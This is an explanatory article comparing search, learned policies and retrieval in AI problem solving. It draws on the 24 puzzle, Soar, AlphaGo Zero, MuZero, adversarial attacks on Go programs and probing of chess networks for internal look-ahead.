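# How AI systems solve problems: search, planning and learned skill compared with retrieving stored solutions

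## What is the difference between searching for a solution, having learned one and looking one up?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can solve a problem in three ways. It can search, which means trying possibilities and checking each one. It can follow a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that it learned in training. Or it can retrieve an answer that already exists. A route planner mostly searches, a network that names the object in a photograph relies on what it learned, and a library catalogue retrieves. Most strong systems combine these methods, and a user who sees only the final answer usually cannot tell which one produced it.

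The modern study of problem solving began in the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon started to describe thinking, in people and in machines, as a search from a starting situation to a goal. Psychologists had mostly studied learning separately. Anderson (1993) thought that research on problem solving would have benefited from learning theory, and that research on learning would have been more productive if researchers had kept problem solving in mind.

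A small arithmetic puzzle can illustrate searching for a solution, having learned one and looking one up. The player must make 24 from four numbers, here 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number once. Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets are allowed. The only answer, apart from swapping the identical numbers, is 8/(3 − 8/3). Subtracting 8/3 from 3 leaves 1/3, and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. People find this puzzle hard because they have to go through a fraction to reach a whole number.

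### Search, planning and checking

A program can search for a solution only if someone has described the problem in the right form. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) gave a standard description in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*. Soar is a software architecture that treats all goal-directed behaviour as search. A state represents a situation, and an operator, which most later writers call an action, turns one state into another. The program starts in an initial state and succeeds when a sequence of operators brings it to a state that satisfies the goal.

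In the puzzle, the initial state is the collection 3, 3, 8, 8. An action replaces two numbers with the result of one operation on them. Dividing an 8 by a 3 leaves 3, 8 and 8/3. Subtracting 8/3 from 3 leaves 8 and 1/3, and dividing 8 by 1/3 leaves 24. Every puzzle that starts with four numbers ends after three actions.

The possibilities form a tree, with the initial state at the root and a branch for every action. Four numbers contain 6 pairs, and each pair allows 6 operations, since order matters in subtraction and division, so there are 36 possible first actions. The second step has three numbers and 18 possible actions, and the third has two numbers and 6 possible actions. The tree has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete sequences, and four of them end in 24, because the opening division can use either 8 and either 3.

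A computer can work through 3,888 sequences in well under a second, but the maximum number of sequences grows quickly with the size of the hand. For a hand of n numbers, it is 3ⁿ⁻¹ × n! × (n − 1)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The number of different hands also grows, but far more slowly.

| Numbers in the hand | Move sequences, at most | Different hands from the numbers 1 to 13 |
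|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108 | 455 |
| 4 | 3,888 | 1,820 |
| 5 | 233,280 | 6,188 |
| 6 | 20,995,200 | 18,564 |

An exhaustive search follows one branch to its end, tests the result, backs up to the last choice and takes the next branch, until it finds an answer or has tried every branch. This is slow, but it is guaranteed to find an answer if one exists within the rules it used, so a search that finds nothing shows that there is none.

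Search counts as planning when the candidates are sequences of actions and the program uses a model, meaning knowledge of what each action does, to work out the results before acting. Arithmetic is a perfect model of this puzzle. A household robot's model is less accurate, so its prediction of what happens when it pulls a drawer may be wrong, and the errors add up along the sequence. Some search involves no planning, such as when a program writes out complete expressions at random and evaluates each one.

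Either way, the program needs a verifier, which is a program, proof checker or judge that decides whether a candidate solution is right or how good it is. For the puzzle, a few lines of code can check that an expression uses each number once and comes to 24, whether it came from a search, a textbook or a lucky guess. Many problems have no such exact check, so a person or another model has to judge the candidate and will sometimes be wrong.

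To drop a bad branch early, a program needs a value estimate, a learned prediction of how likely a situation is to end in success. Verifying finished candidates does not help with this. The opening moves 8 ÷ 3 and 3 × 8 can each be continued in 108 ways, but only one continuation of 8 ÷ 3 works and none of 3 × 8 does. With a perfect value estimate, the program would need to look only one action ahead each time, examining 36 + 18 + 6 = 60 states in all.

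But a poor estimate misdirects the search. Anderson argues that people solve problems mainly by means-ends analysis, choosing steps that bring them closer to the goal. A player who applies this crudely to this hand picks 3 × 8 at once because it makes 24, but is then left with another 3 and 8 and no way to get rid of them.

### What a policy can and cannot reach

Someone who has played thousands of hands thinks of a few moves without running through 36 openings. The machine counterpart is a policy, a learned rule that gives each possible next step a probability in the current situation.

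Suppose a policy gives each of the three right moves a probability of 0.2. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the policy needs 1/0.008 = 125 attempts on average. Picking every move at random would take 972 on average. If training raises each probability to 0.5, the average falls to 8. At the original success rate of 0.008, 125 attempts include at least one success only about 63% of the time. Researchers who test language models use a related measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

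Because the probabilities multiply, a low probability for one move can make the whole solution very unlikely. A policy that gives any of the three right moves probability zero never succeeds. Networks rarely output an exact zero, but a very small probability can have much the same effect. If one right move has a probability of one in a million and the other two have 0.2 each, the policy needs 25 million attempts on average, far more than the 3,888 needed to try every sequence. This is one reason game programs combine a policy with search.

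### Looking the answer up

The third method is to look up the answer in a table. There are 1,820 different hands of four numbers from 1 to 13, and a file with an answer for each, or a note that none exists, is tiny by modern standards. Lookup is immediate and always correct for the hands in the table.

If the target changes to 25, the table becomes useless because it holds only ways to make 24. It can't supply even an easy answer such as 3 × 3 + 8 + 8 for the hand 3, 3, 8, 8. The search program needs only one number changed in its verifier. A policy would probably do better than the table but worse than the search program, since some of what it learned would still help and some would push it toward the old target.

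A system can retrieve a solution from a lookup table, a database, a web page or text that a network memorised in training. In each case the solution already exists, and the system only has to find the right one and recognise that it fits the problem.

### Where language models come in

A large language model can do all of these things, which makes it powerful but hard to classify. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) define a language model in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* as a function from a text prompt to a probability distribution over possible outputs, from which the system draws its response. Prompt and response both consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In practice, most models produce a response one token at a time. Such a model is therefore a policy in which the state is the text so far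 and an action is the next token.

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the network receives an enormous amount of text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Mathematically, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. The result is a base model. If the training text includes pages about the 24 puzzle, pretraining makes the model more likely to produce the answers on those pages. It also strengthens whatever general arithmetic helps to predict text.

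In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a verifier scores them, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failures less likely. If the model gives each of the three right moves for the hand 3, 3, 8, 8 a probability of 0.2, a thousand attempts would contain about eight successes. If any of those moves had a probability of zero, no attempt would succeed, and the model would learn nothing from this hand about how to solve it.

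Developers used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Liu and colleagues liken this to the think-aloud method in psychology, in which people talk through a problem while they solve it.

A language model can also be part of a larger system that includes an explicit search. Liu and colleagues describe the Modular Agentic Planner, in which separate language-model modules break up the task, propose actions, watch for errors, predict the next state, evaluate it and coordinate the other modules. A tree search helps choose the action. Language models thus provide the policy, the model of the world and the value estimate, while the search is a separate part of the design. The system did well on multi-step puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

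### Preparation and deliberation

Search computes a solution after the problem arrives, while a table or a policy relies on computation mostly done beforehand. Newell based a general comparison on this difference in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) summarises the book's larger aim as getting cognitive science to build theories that cover the full range of perception, thought and action. The book used Soar as its worked example.

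Newell called the knowledge a system has stored in advance preparation, and the search it does at run time deliberation. A graph with preparation on one axis and deliberation on the other shows each system as a point. Curves of equal performance slope downward on this graph, because a system can store more and search less, or the reverse, and still do equally well. To reach a higher curve, it has to increase one without reducing the other enough to cancel the gain.

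Exhaustive search and the full table are at opposite ends of one such curve. Both solve every four-number hand that has an answer, so the choice between them depends on how many hands need solving. Filling the table by exhaustive search means going through up to 1,820 × 3,888 = 7,076,160 sequences. That is a waste for somebody who expects to play ten hands, but clearly worth doing for a website that serves the puzzle to thousands of people a day.

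*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) graphs the trade-off between search and knowledge and supports the graph with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers. Earlier chess results had seemed to contradict such a graph, since they suggested that a program's strength rises linearly with search depth. Junghanns and Schaeffer attribute this to peculiarities of chess and chess programs. The shape of the curve in one game may therefore not hold in another, let alone in work outside games.

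Language models show a similar trade-off between the computation used in training and the computation used in answering. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested copies of OLMo-2-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (weights), saved at different points in its pretraining. It estimated the computation for training as 6nt, for n parameters and t training tokens, and the computation for answering as 2nw, for w generated words. The researchers set a target number of correct answers on an adversarial set of school mathematics problems and plotted how much computation each copy needed at answering time to reach it. They made the model work longer by appending the word "Wait," to its output. Copies with more training needed less computation at answering time to reach the same score.

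On those formulas, generating a word takes a third as much compute as training on a token. But developers train a model once, while every answer takes more compute, so heavy use favours doing more of the work in training, just as it favours preparing the table in advance. The experiment covers one model and one kind of question, and the trade-off between training and answering may well differ elsewhere.

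### Why the three are hard to tell apart

A system can move along Newell's graph by storing the results of its searches. Soar is designed to do this. When it has 36 possible openings and no reason to prefer one, it reaches what Rosenbloom and colleagues call an impasse. It then sets a subgoal of finding the best opening, and can search for it by trying openings out. Once it has a result, a process called chunking writes a new rule. The rule's action is the result, and its conditions are the features of the original situation that the result depended on. Soar finds these features by tracing back through the rules that fired while it worked on the subgoal. When the same situation comes up again, the new rule fires immediately, so Soar reaches no impasse and does not search.

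Someone who sees only the second hand sees an instant answer and may call it memory, while someone who watched the first hand saw a search. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, since Rosenbloom and colleagues describe every rule in Soar's long-term memory as a unit of retrieval, including rules that encode what most people would call skill. It seems more useful to ask how widely a rule applies. A rule that returns the finished answer to a single hand is a stored solution, while one that favours a certain kind of opening across many hands is part of a policy.

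Reinforcement learning gradually produces the same shift in neural networks. A model that starts at 125 attempts per success keeps training on its successes. When the probability of each right move has reached 0.9, the model solves the hand on the first attempt about 73% of the time. It now does by habit what it first did by trial and error, but the final answer doesn't show this change.

The opposite mistake is to take memory for reasoning. The hand 3, 3, 8, 8 is a well-known hard case, and explanations of it tend to start with the tempting 3 × 8, reach a dead end, and only then try a fraction. A network that had memorised such an explanation could reproduce it, false starts included, and the result would read like a search. A model with tools could also produce the same text by querying the web, or by writing a short program that tries all 3,888 sequences and reporting what it prints. An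 easy first test is to ask for 25 instead of 24, because a memorised answer to the old question would then be wrong. A model that passes could have used either search or a policy, or could have encountered the new version somewhere too.

### What counts as a new solution

Whether an answer is new is separate from how the system got it. Most later discussion uses distinctions drawn by the philosopher Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. A P-creative (psychological) idea is new to whoever produced it, even if others had it before, while an H-creative (historical) idea is one that nobody has had before. A program that comes up with the expression 8/(3 − 8/3) without a stored copy is P-creative at most. Boden's example of an H-creative machine is a program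 from the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional chip earned a patent, which the law grants only for inventions that are not obvious to a skilled person.

A solution is new to an AI system if it is absent from the system's training data and data stores, and new to the world if it is absent from all earlier human and machine work.

Boden also separates three ways of arriving at an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did in describing the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, a "conceptual space" with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules, which makes previously excluded ideas possible. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who gave up the constraint that organic molecules had to be strings of carbon atoms. This allowed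 benzene to be a ring and opened a whole area of chemistry. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) likewise describes the deepest creativity as thinking something that one's existing conceptual spaces had ruled out.

As with benzene, a wrong assumption can rule out the puzzle's solution. A player who assumes that every intermediate result must be a whole number can search all the remaining sequences and find nothing. Without that assumption, the player can also try 8/3.

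Some theorists object that changing the rules is just exploration in a space of possible rules. Boden replies that transformation, unlike exploration, changes the space's initial rules, but concedes that the border between them is vague. Any rule change, however slight, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial. Boden also does not treat exploration as inferior. Most professional scientists and artists who produce historically new work do it by exploring, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time that way.

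Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI, because programs of the time lacked the broad knowledge of the world needed to tell an apt combination from a random one. That ranking is less convincing now that language models acquire much of this knowledge in pretraining.

Boden's kinds apply to poems and paintings as well as to proofs. A scale of three grades is easier to use for procedures, which are sequences of steps that solve a whole class of problems. The lowest grade is a known procedure applied to a new problem. For example, a system that has learned to make a fraction early and cancel it at the end might be given 3, 3, 7, 7 for the first time and answer 7 × (3 + 3/7). Exhaustive search also stays at this grade, however many unseen hands it solves, because its procedure never changes.

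The next case is a new combination of known procedures. Suppose a system can search forward from the numbers and work backward from a target, but has never done both on one problem. If the last step uses an 8 to reach 24, the other three numbers (3, 3 and 8) have to make 16, 32, −16, 3, 192 or 1/3. A forward search of those three numbers, with at most 108 sequences, finds 1/3.

The highest grade is a new component, a step or concept that the system did not have and that is more than a rearrangement of what it had. Fractions would be a new component for the player who knew only whole numbers, but for anyone who learned fractions at school, the same answer is a combination at best. A grade therefore means little without a list of what the system could already do, and for a language model trained on trillions of tokens of text, making that list is most of the work of grading.

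## What does search add to a learned policy?

Board games are good for measuring what search adds to a policy, because the strongest programs keep the two separate. A neural network supplies the policy and the value estimate, and a search program runs the network many times before each move. A researcher can turn the search off, have the program play the move to which the network gives the highest probability, and measure how much weaker the program becomes. The rules of the game also give the search a perfect model and an exact way to determine who won.

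Most of this work traces back to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo's training started from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with only the rules. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's search and training in enough detail to follow step by step.

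### How the tree search works

AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search. The name comes from older programs, which evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero instead evaluates positions with its network, which gives a probability for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win).

The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For each move it stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, has four stages.

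1. Selection: from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U, until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree, with N = 0 and Q = 0 for each of its moves.
3. Evaluation: the network processes the new position once. Its move probabilities become the P values there, and it also returns v.
4. Backup: the program retraces its path, adds 1 to N for each move on it and includes v in each average Q. The sign of v flips from one level to the next, since a good position for one player is bad for the other.

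The term U makes the program explore:

U = c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. U is large for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations, so √(ΣN) is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
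|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.174 |
| B | 0.30 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.208 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.333 | 0.233 |

C has the lowest average so far, but the next simulation goes to C because two visits are very little evidence. If the new position is worth −0.40, C's average drops to −0.20 and the following simulation goes to B. If it is worth +0.50, C's average rises to 0.10 and the following simulation goes to C again.

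A move with no visits is scored by U alone. If the other moves' total scores have settled at about 0.1 and c is 1, a move with a prior probability of 1% gets its first visit after about 100 simulations. A move with a prior of 0.01% needs about a million, or 40,000 if c is 5. Search can therefore correct the policy's ranking, but it is slow to reach moves with very low priors.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. When playing at full strength, it chose the move that the search had visited most.

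### How search trains the policy

In the table's 100 simulations, the search visits three moves 80, 18 and 2 times, after the policy had given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Choosing moves by their share of visits usually produces much stronger play than choosing by the original probabilities, so the network can be trained to match those shares. It learns to output 80%, 18% and 2% without searching, and the next search starts from these new probabilities.

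Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this loop expert iteration. The network, called the apprentice, plays games against itself to produce positions. The search, called the expert, looks for a good move in each position, and the network trains on the results. The improved network then guides the next round of search. Training lets the network apply what the search found in individual positions to positions the search never examined.

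Their experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search of 10,000 simulations per move, until the two were about equally strong. Without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the plain search. When the same network guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. Calling the network made the search about half as fast, but speed mattered little by comparison. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search won only 56% of games.

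The choice of training target also affected playing strength. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, and another learned how the search had divided its visits among the possible moves. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, which means it should win about 57% of games against the first. Visit shares carry more information than the chosen move because they also show which alternatives were nearly as good.

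AlphaGo Zero trained on both the visits and the result of each game. For a position with visit shares π and final result z (+1 or −1), training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part improves the value estimate and the second pulls the move probabilities p toward the visit shares. During self-play, the program also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of a quarter, so that it sometimes tried moves the policy had written off. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

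In Newell's terms, the loop turns deliberation into preparation, as chunking does in Soar.

The same training method works for games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours of training in each. The skill does not carry over between games, though. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

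AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which removes that requirement by learning its own model of the game. The model only has to predict what the search uses, which is the policy, the value and any immediate reward, so it does not have to reconstruct the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set new records on 57 Atari video games.

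MuZero's Atari results suggest that search can improve a policy during training yet add little during play. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, extra search during play helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even when it used its policy alone, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. Inaccuracies in the learned model may also have limited the benefit of more search.

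Search during training still made a large difference. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, a comparable network trained by a standard method without search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. A program can therefore gain much of its skill from search during training, even if it hardly searches when it plays.

### How much strength search adds

After a longer training run of 40 days, Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament both with and without search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with the network alone. Under the Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. No one has tested the formula at such a large gap, but search clearly made the program much stronger.

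Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which ran a full search on 176 graphics processors. Two years of better training had nearly made up for the lack of search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of comparison in chess, using AlphaZero and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero. They tested each network without search in two ways, either playing the policy's most likely move or using the value estimate to compare the positions one move ahead.

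| Program | Policy alone | Value estimate, one move ahead | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not tested | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings are on different scales, so only ratings within a row can be compared. The chess programs used only 400 simulations per move, which may be one reason they gained less. When Leela chose moves by using its value estimate to look one move ahead, it came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search.

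In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search can be replaced by training in the game Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. On the largest board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training compute, a program needed only about one-fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. For example, a program that had needed to search 150 positions per move would need only 10. This trade-off ends when the program searches a single position per move.

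Jones had expected search to need less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

Hex is a small game with simple rules, and the best programs in the study already played the 9 × 9 board almost perfectly. The trade-off between training and search may differ in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites evidence that playing strength scales similarly with training compute and network size in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result does not measure how much search the training replaces.

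### Chess without search

If training can replace search, a large enough network might not need search. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The network plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

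The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast games) against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the puzzle result, and the network must have learned a rule that works in new positions.

The same network, however, rated only 2,299 against other programs. Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, rated 2,711 in the same tournament and solved 99.8% of the puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the network rated lower against programs than against humans: the two groups of players may not be comparable, humans tend to resign lost games that programs play on, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

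Some of the weaknesses follow directly from the lack of search. The training data gave every forced win the same score of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so in a winning position the network could switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. To fix this, the researchers used Stockfish to choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, so even this program used some search to finish its games. The network also received only the current position, so it could not detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

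The network also depends on familiar kinds of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that its play drops toward amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The pieces move by almost the same rules, so a search program needs little adjustment, but many of the patterns the network learned no longer fit.

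A network can sometimes judge in one step a position that a search has trouble with. In a chess fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break. A search may examine many harmless moves and still rate the stronger side as ahead, because nothing within its range shows that the attack fails. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network without search finds the only move that holds the fortress and correctly rates the position as a draw. There is some evidence that such networks look ahead internally.

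By 2026, searchless networks had become stronger and needed much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that an earlier Leela network had played with 600 positions of search per move. The new network was rated 2,374 when it followed its policy and 2,466 when it compared positions one move ahead. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,299, and it used more than 50 times as much computation per move as the new network did when following its policy.

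Top chess engines still use search despite these gains. Monroe and colleagues' network made the full Leela engine more than 100 Elo points stronger than it was with an older type of network, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine cup. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela as of April 2026, but these come from an engine list and are not comparable with the ratings above.

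Search also can't make up for a poor network in a reasonable amount of time. In tests reported in *CHSM8* (2026), the rating of a small chess model called ChessLFM rose from 1,687 to 2,001 when it used its own search, but its time per move rose from 24 to 759 milliseconds. The searchless networks of Ruoss and colleagues rated between 2,403 and 2,584 in the same tests and took at most 23 milliseconds per move.

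Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that imitating a search is the wrong goal for a network that will play without one. The share of search visits each move receives is only a rough guide to which move wins most often when no search follows. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they contain few of the positions the network reaches in its own games. They trained the released Leela network further by self-play, without search. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

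The improvements came from puzzles that the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, it had ranked the right move second. Further training moved some of these moves into first place, but it recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. A tree search can still find such a move if it runs long enough. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains on tactical tests but lost about 260 Elo points in play.

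Miłosz and colleagues also object to calling these networks grandmasters. Almost all the evidence from games against humans comes from online blitz, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games, where a human opponent has time to search.

### Has search found new ways to play?

The best-known example of a new idea from a game program is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge when professionals would normally have played closer to the edge, and some commentators first thought the move was a mistake. DeepMind's team used a policy network trained on human games to estimate that a human would choose the move with a probability of about one in ten thousand.

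A program that always played the move that network rated most likely would never have played move 37. By the arithmetic above, a search might need tens of thousands to a million simulations just to try a move with such a low prior. After that, the search can keep returning to the move only if the positions that follow it score well. Here, search and the value estimate together outweighed a preference learned from people. Still, this was one move in one game. Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, so a move can be new without involving a new method.

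The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero discovered are better evidence, because players can use a corner sequence in many games, which makes it closer to a procedure. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences that professionals use and later came to favour variants they had not known. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player, so self-play had not simply taught it to play as humans do.

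If the programs had found something useful, human players should have been able to learn from it. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 with the choices of KataGo, a superhuman open-source program. The quality of the human moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then improved sharply.

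The players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if no earlier game in their data had the same sequence up to and including that move. Before 2016, novel moves scored on average about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Shin and colleagues checked in several ways whether the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from it. It rose for moves 21 to 50 as well, by which point nearly every game has diverged from earlier ones. Memorised openings therefore can't account for all of the improvement. But the study compares periods and has no group of professionals who lacked access to the programs, so other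 changes in the game could have contributed. It also uses KataGo's evaluations to measure quality, which favours players who adopt KataGo's general style.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) tested the transfer of ideas more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play its search chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not already account for. Four chess grandmasters then solved puzzles built around these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kind.

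All four improved, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. These percentages fit rounds of 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain may have been a single extra puzzle. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The study is reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's play contains ideas that strong players lack and can learn, but it is too small to show how many there are or how much they help in real games.

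### Errors that deeper search does not fix

A superhuman program can misjudge a position that an amateur would understand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program built only to beat KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a group of stones in a closed ring, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

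More search did not reliably prevent this. The attacker could still beat KataGo when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, thousands of times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. This is because Q is the average value of the positions searched after a move. Suppose 990 of 1,000 positions have a mistaken value of +0.9, and only the ten that reach the capture have the correct value of −1. The average is still 0.88. Further simulations will gradually shift toward the capture, since it is the opponent's best reply, but the capture may be unavoidable by the time the average falls enough to change KataGo's move.

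KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still worked. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move. Because both the attacker and the defender changed, the two figures don't show how much the deeper search helped. Both win rates were lower than the original attack's against KataGo without the extra training, so that training probably made the attack harder.

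## Can a network plan internally, with no search program around it?

A researcher can print every line of play that AlphaZero or Leela examines during its tree search. When the network plays without search, it turns the position into move probabilities in one pass through its layers and leaves no such record. It may find a good move by working out the moves that follow, or by using learned rules about the current position, such as the value of a knight that attacks two pieces at once. The moves don't show which method it used, so researchers study the activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on.

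Researchers look for both look-ahead and planning in networks. A network looks ahead when it represents later moves and uses them to choose the next one. Planning also requires the network to compare several possible sequences of actions and drop the worse ones.

### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Suppose the probe has to predict whether a box in a puzzle will next move up, down, left, right or not at all. It has a list of weights for each of these five options, with one weight per activation. For each option, it multiplies the activations by their weights and adds up the results, then it predicts the option with the highest total. To train the probe, researchers record many games, note what happened to the box later and adjust the weights to predict that outcome.

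The probe has to be simple, since a powerful one could solve the puzzle itself. Researchers also train the same probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does much worse on these, the trained network must have computed most of the information the probe found in it.

That still doesn't prove that the network uses the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning.

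Researchers test which information a network uses by changing its activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two almost identical inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. In ablation, they set activations to zero. In steering, they add a vector that pushes the network toward a particular option, often the probe's weights for that option. A large enough change can disrupt any network, so a careful experiment also tries random changes of the same size as a control.

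### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network without its search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Information about a future move could therefore appear in the activations for the square where the piece will land.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves (the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move). They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules might be enough for those. They also removed the puzzles that the full network failed, since it might not represent the best line in those at all, and were left with about 22,500.

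Patching needs a second, slightly different position for each puzzle. The researchers generated many small changes, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

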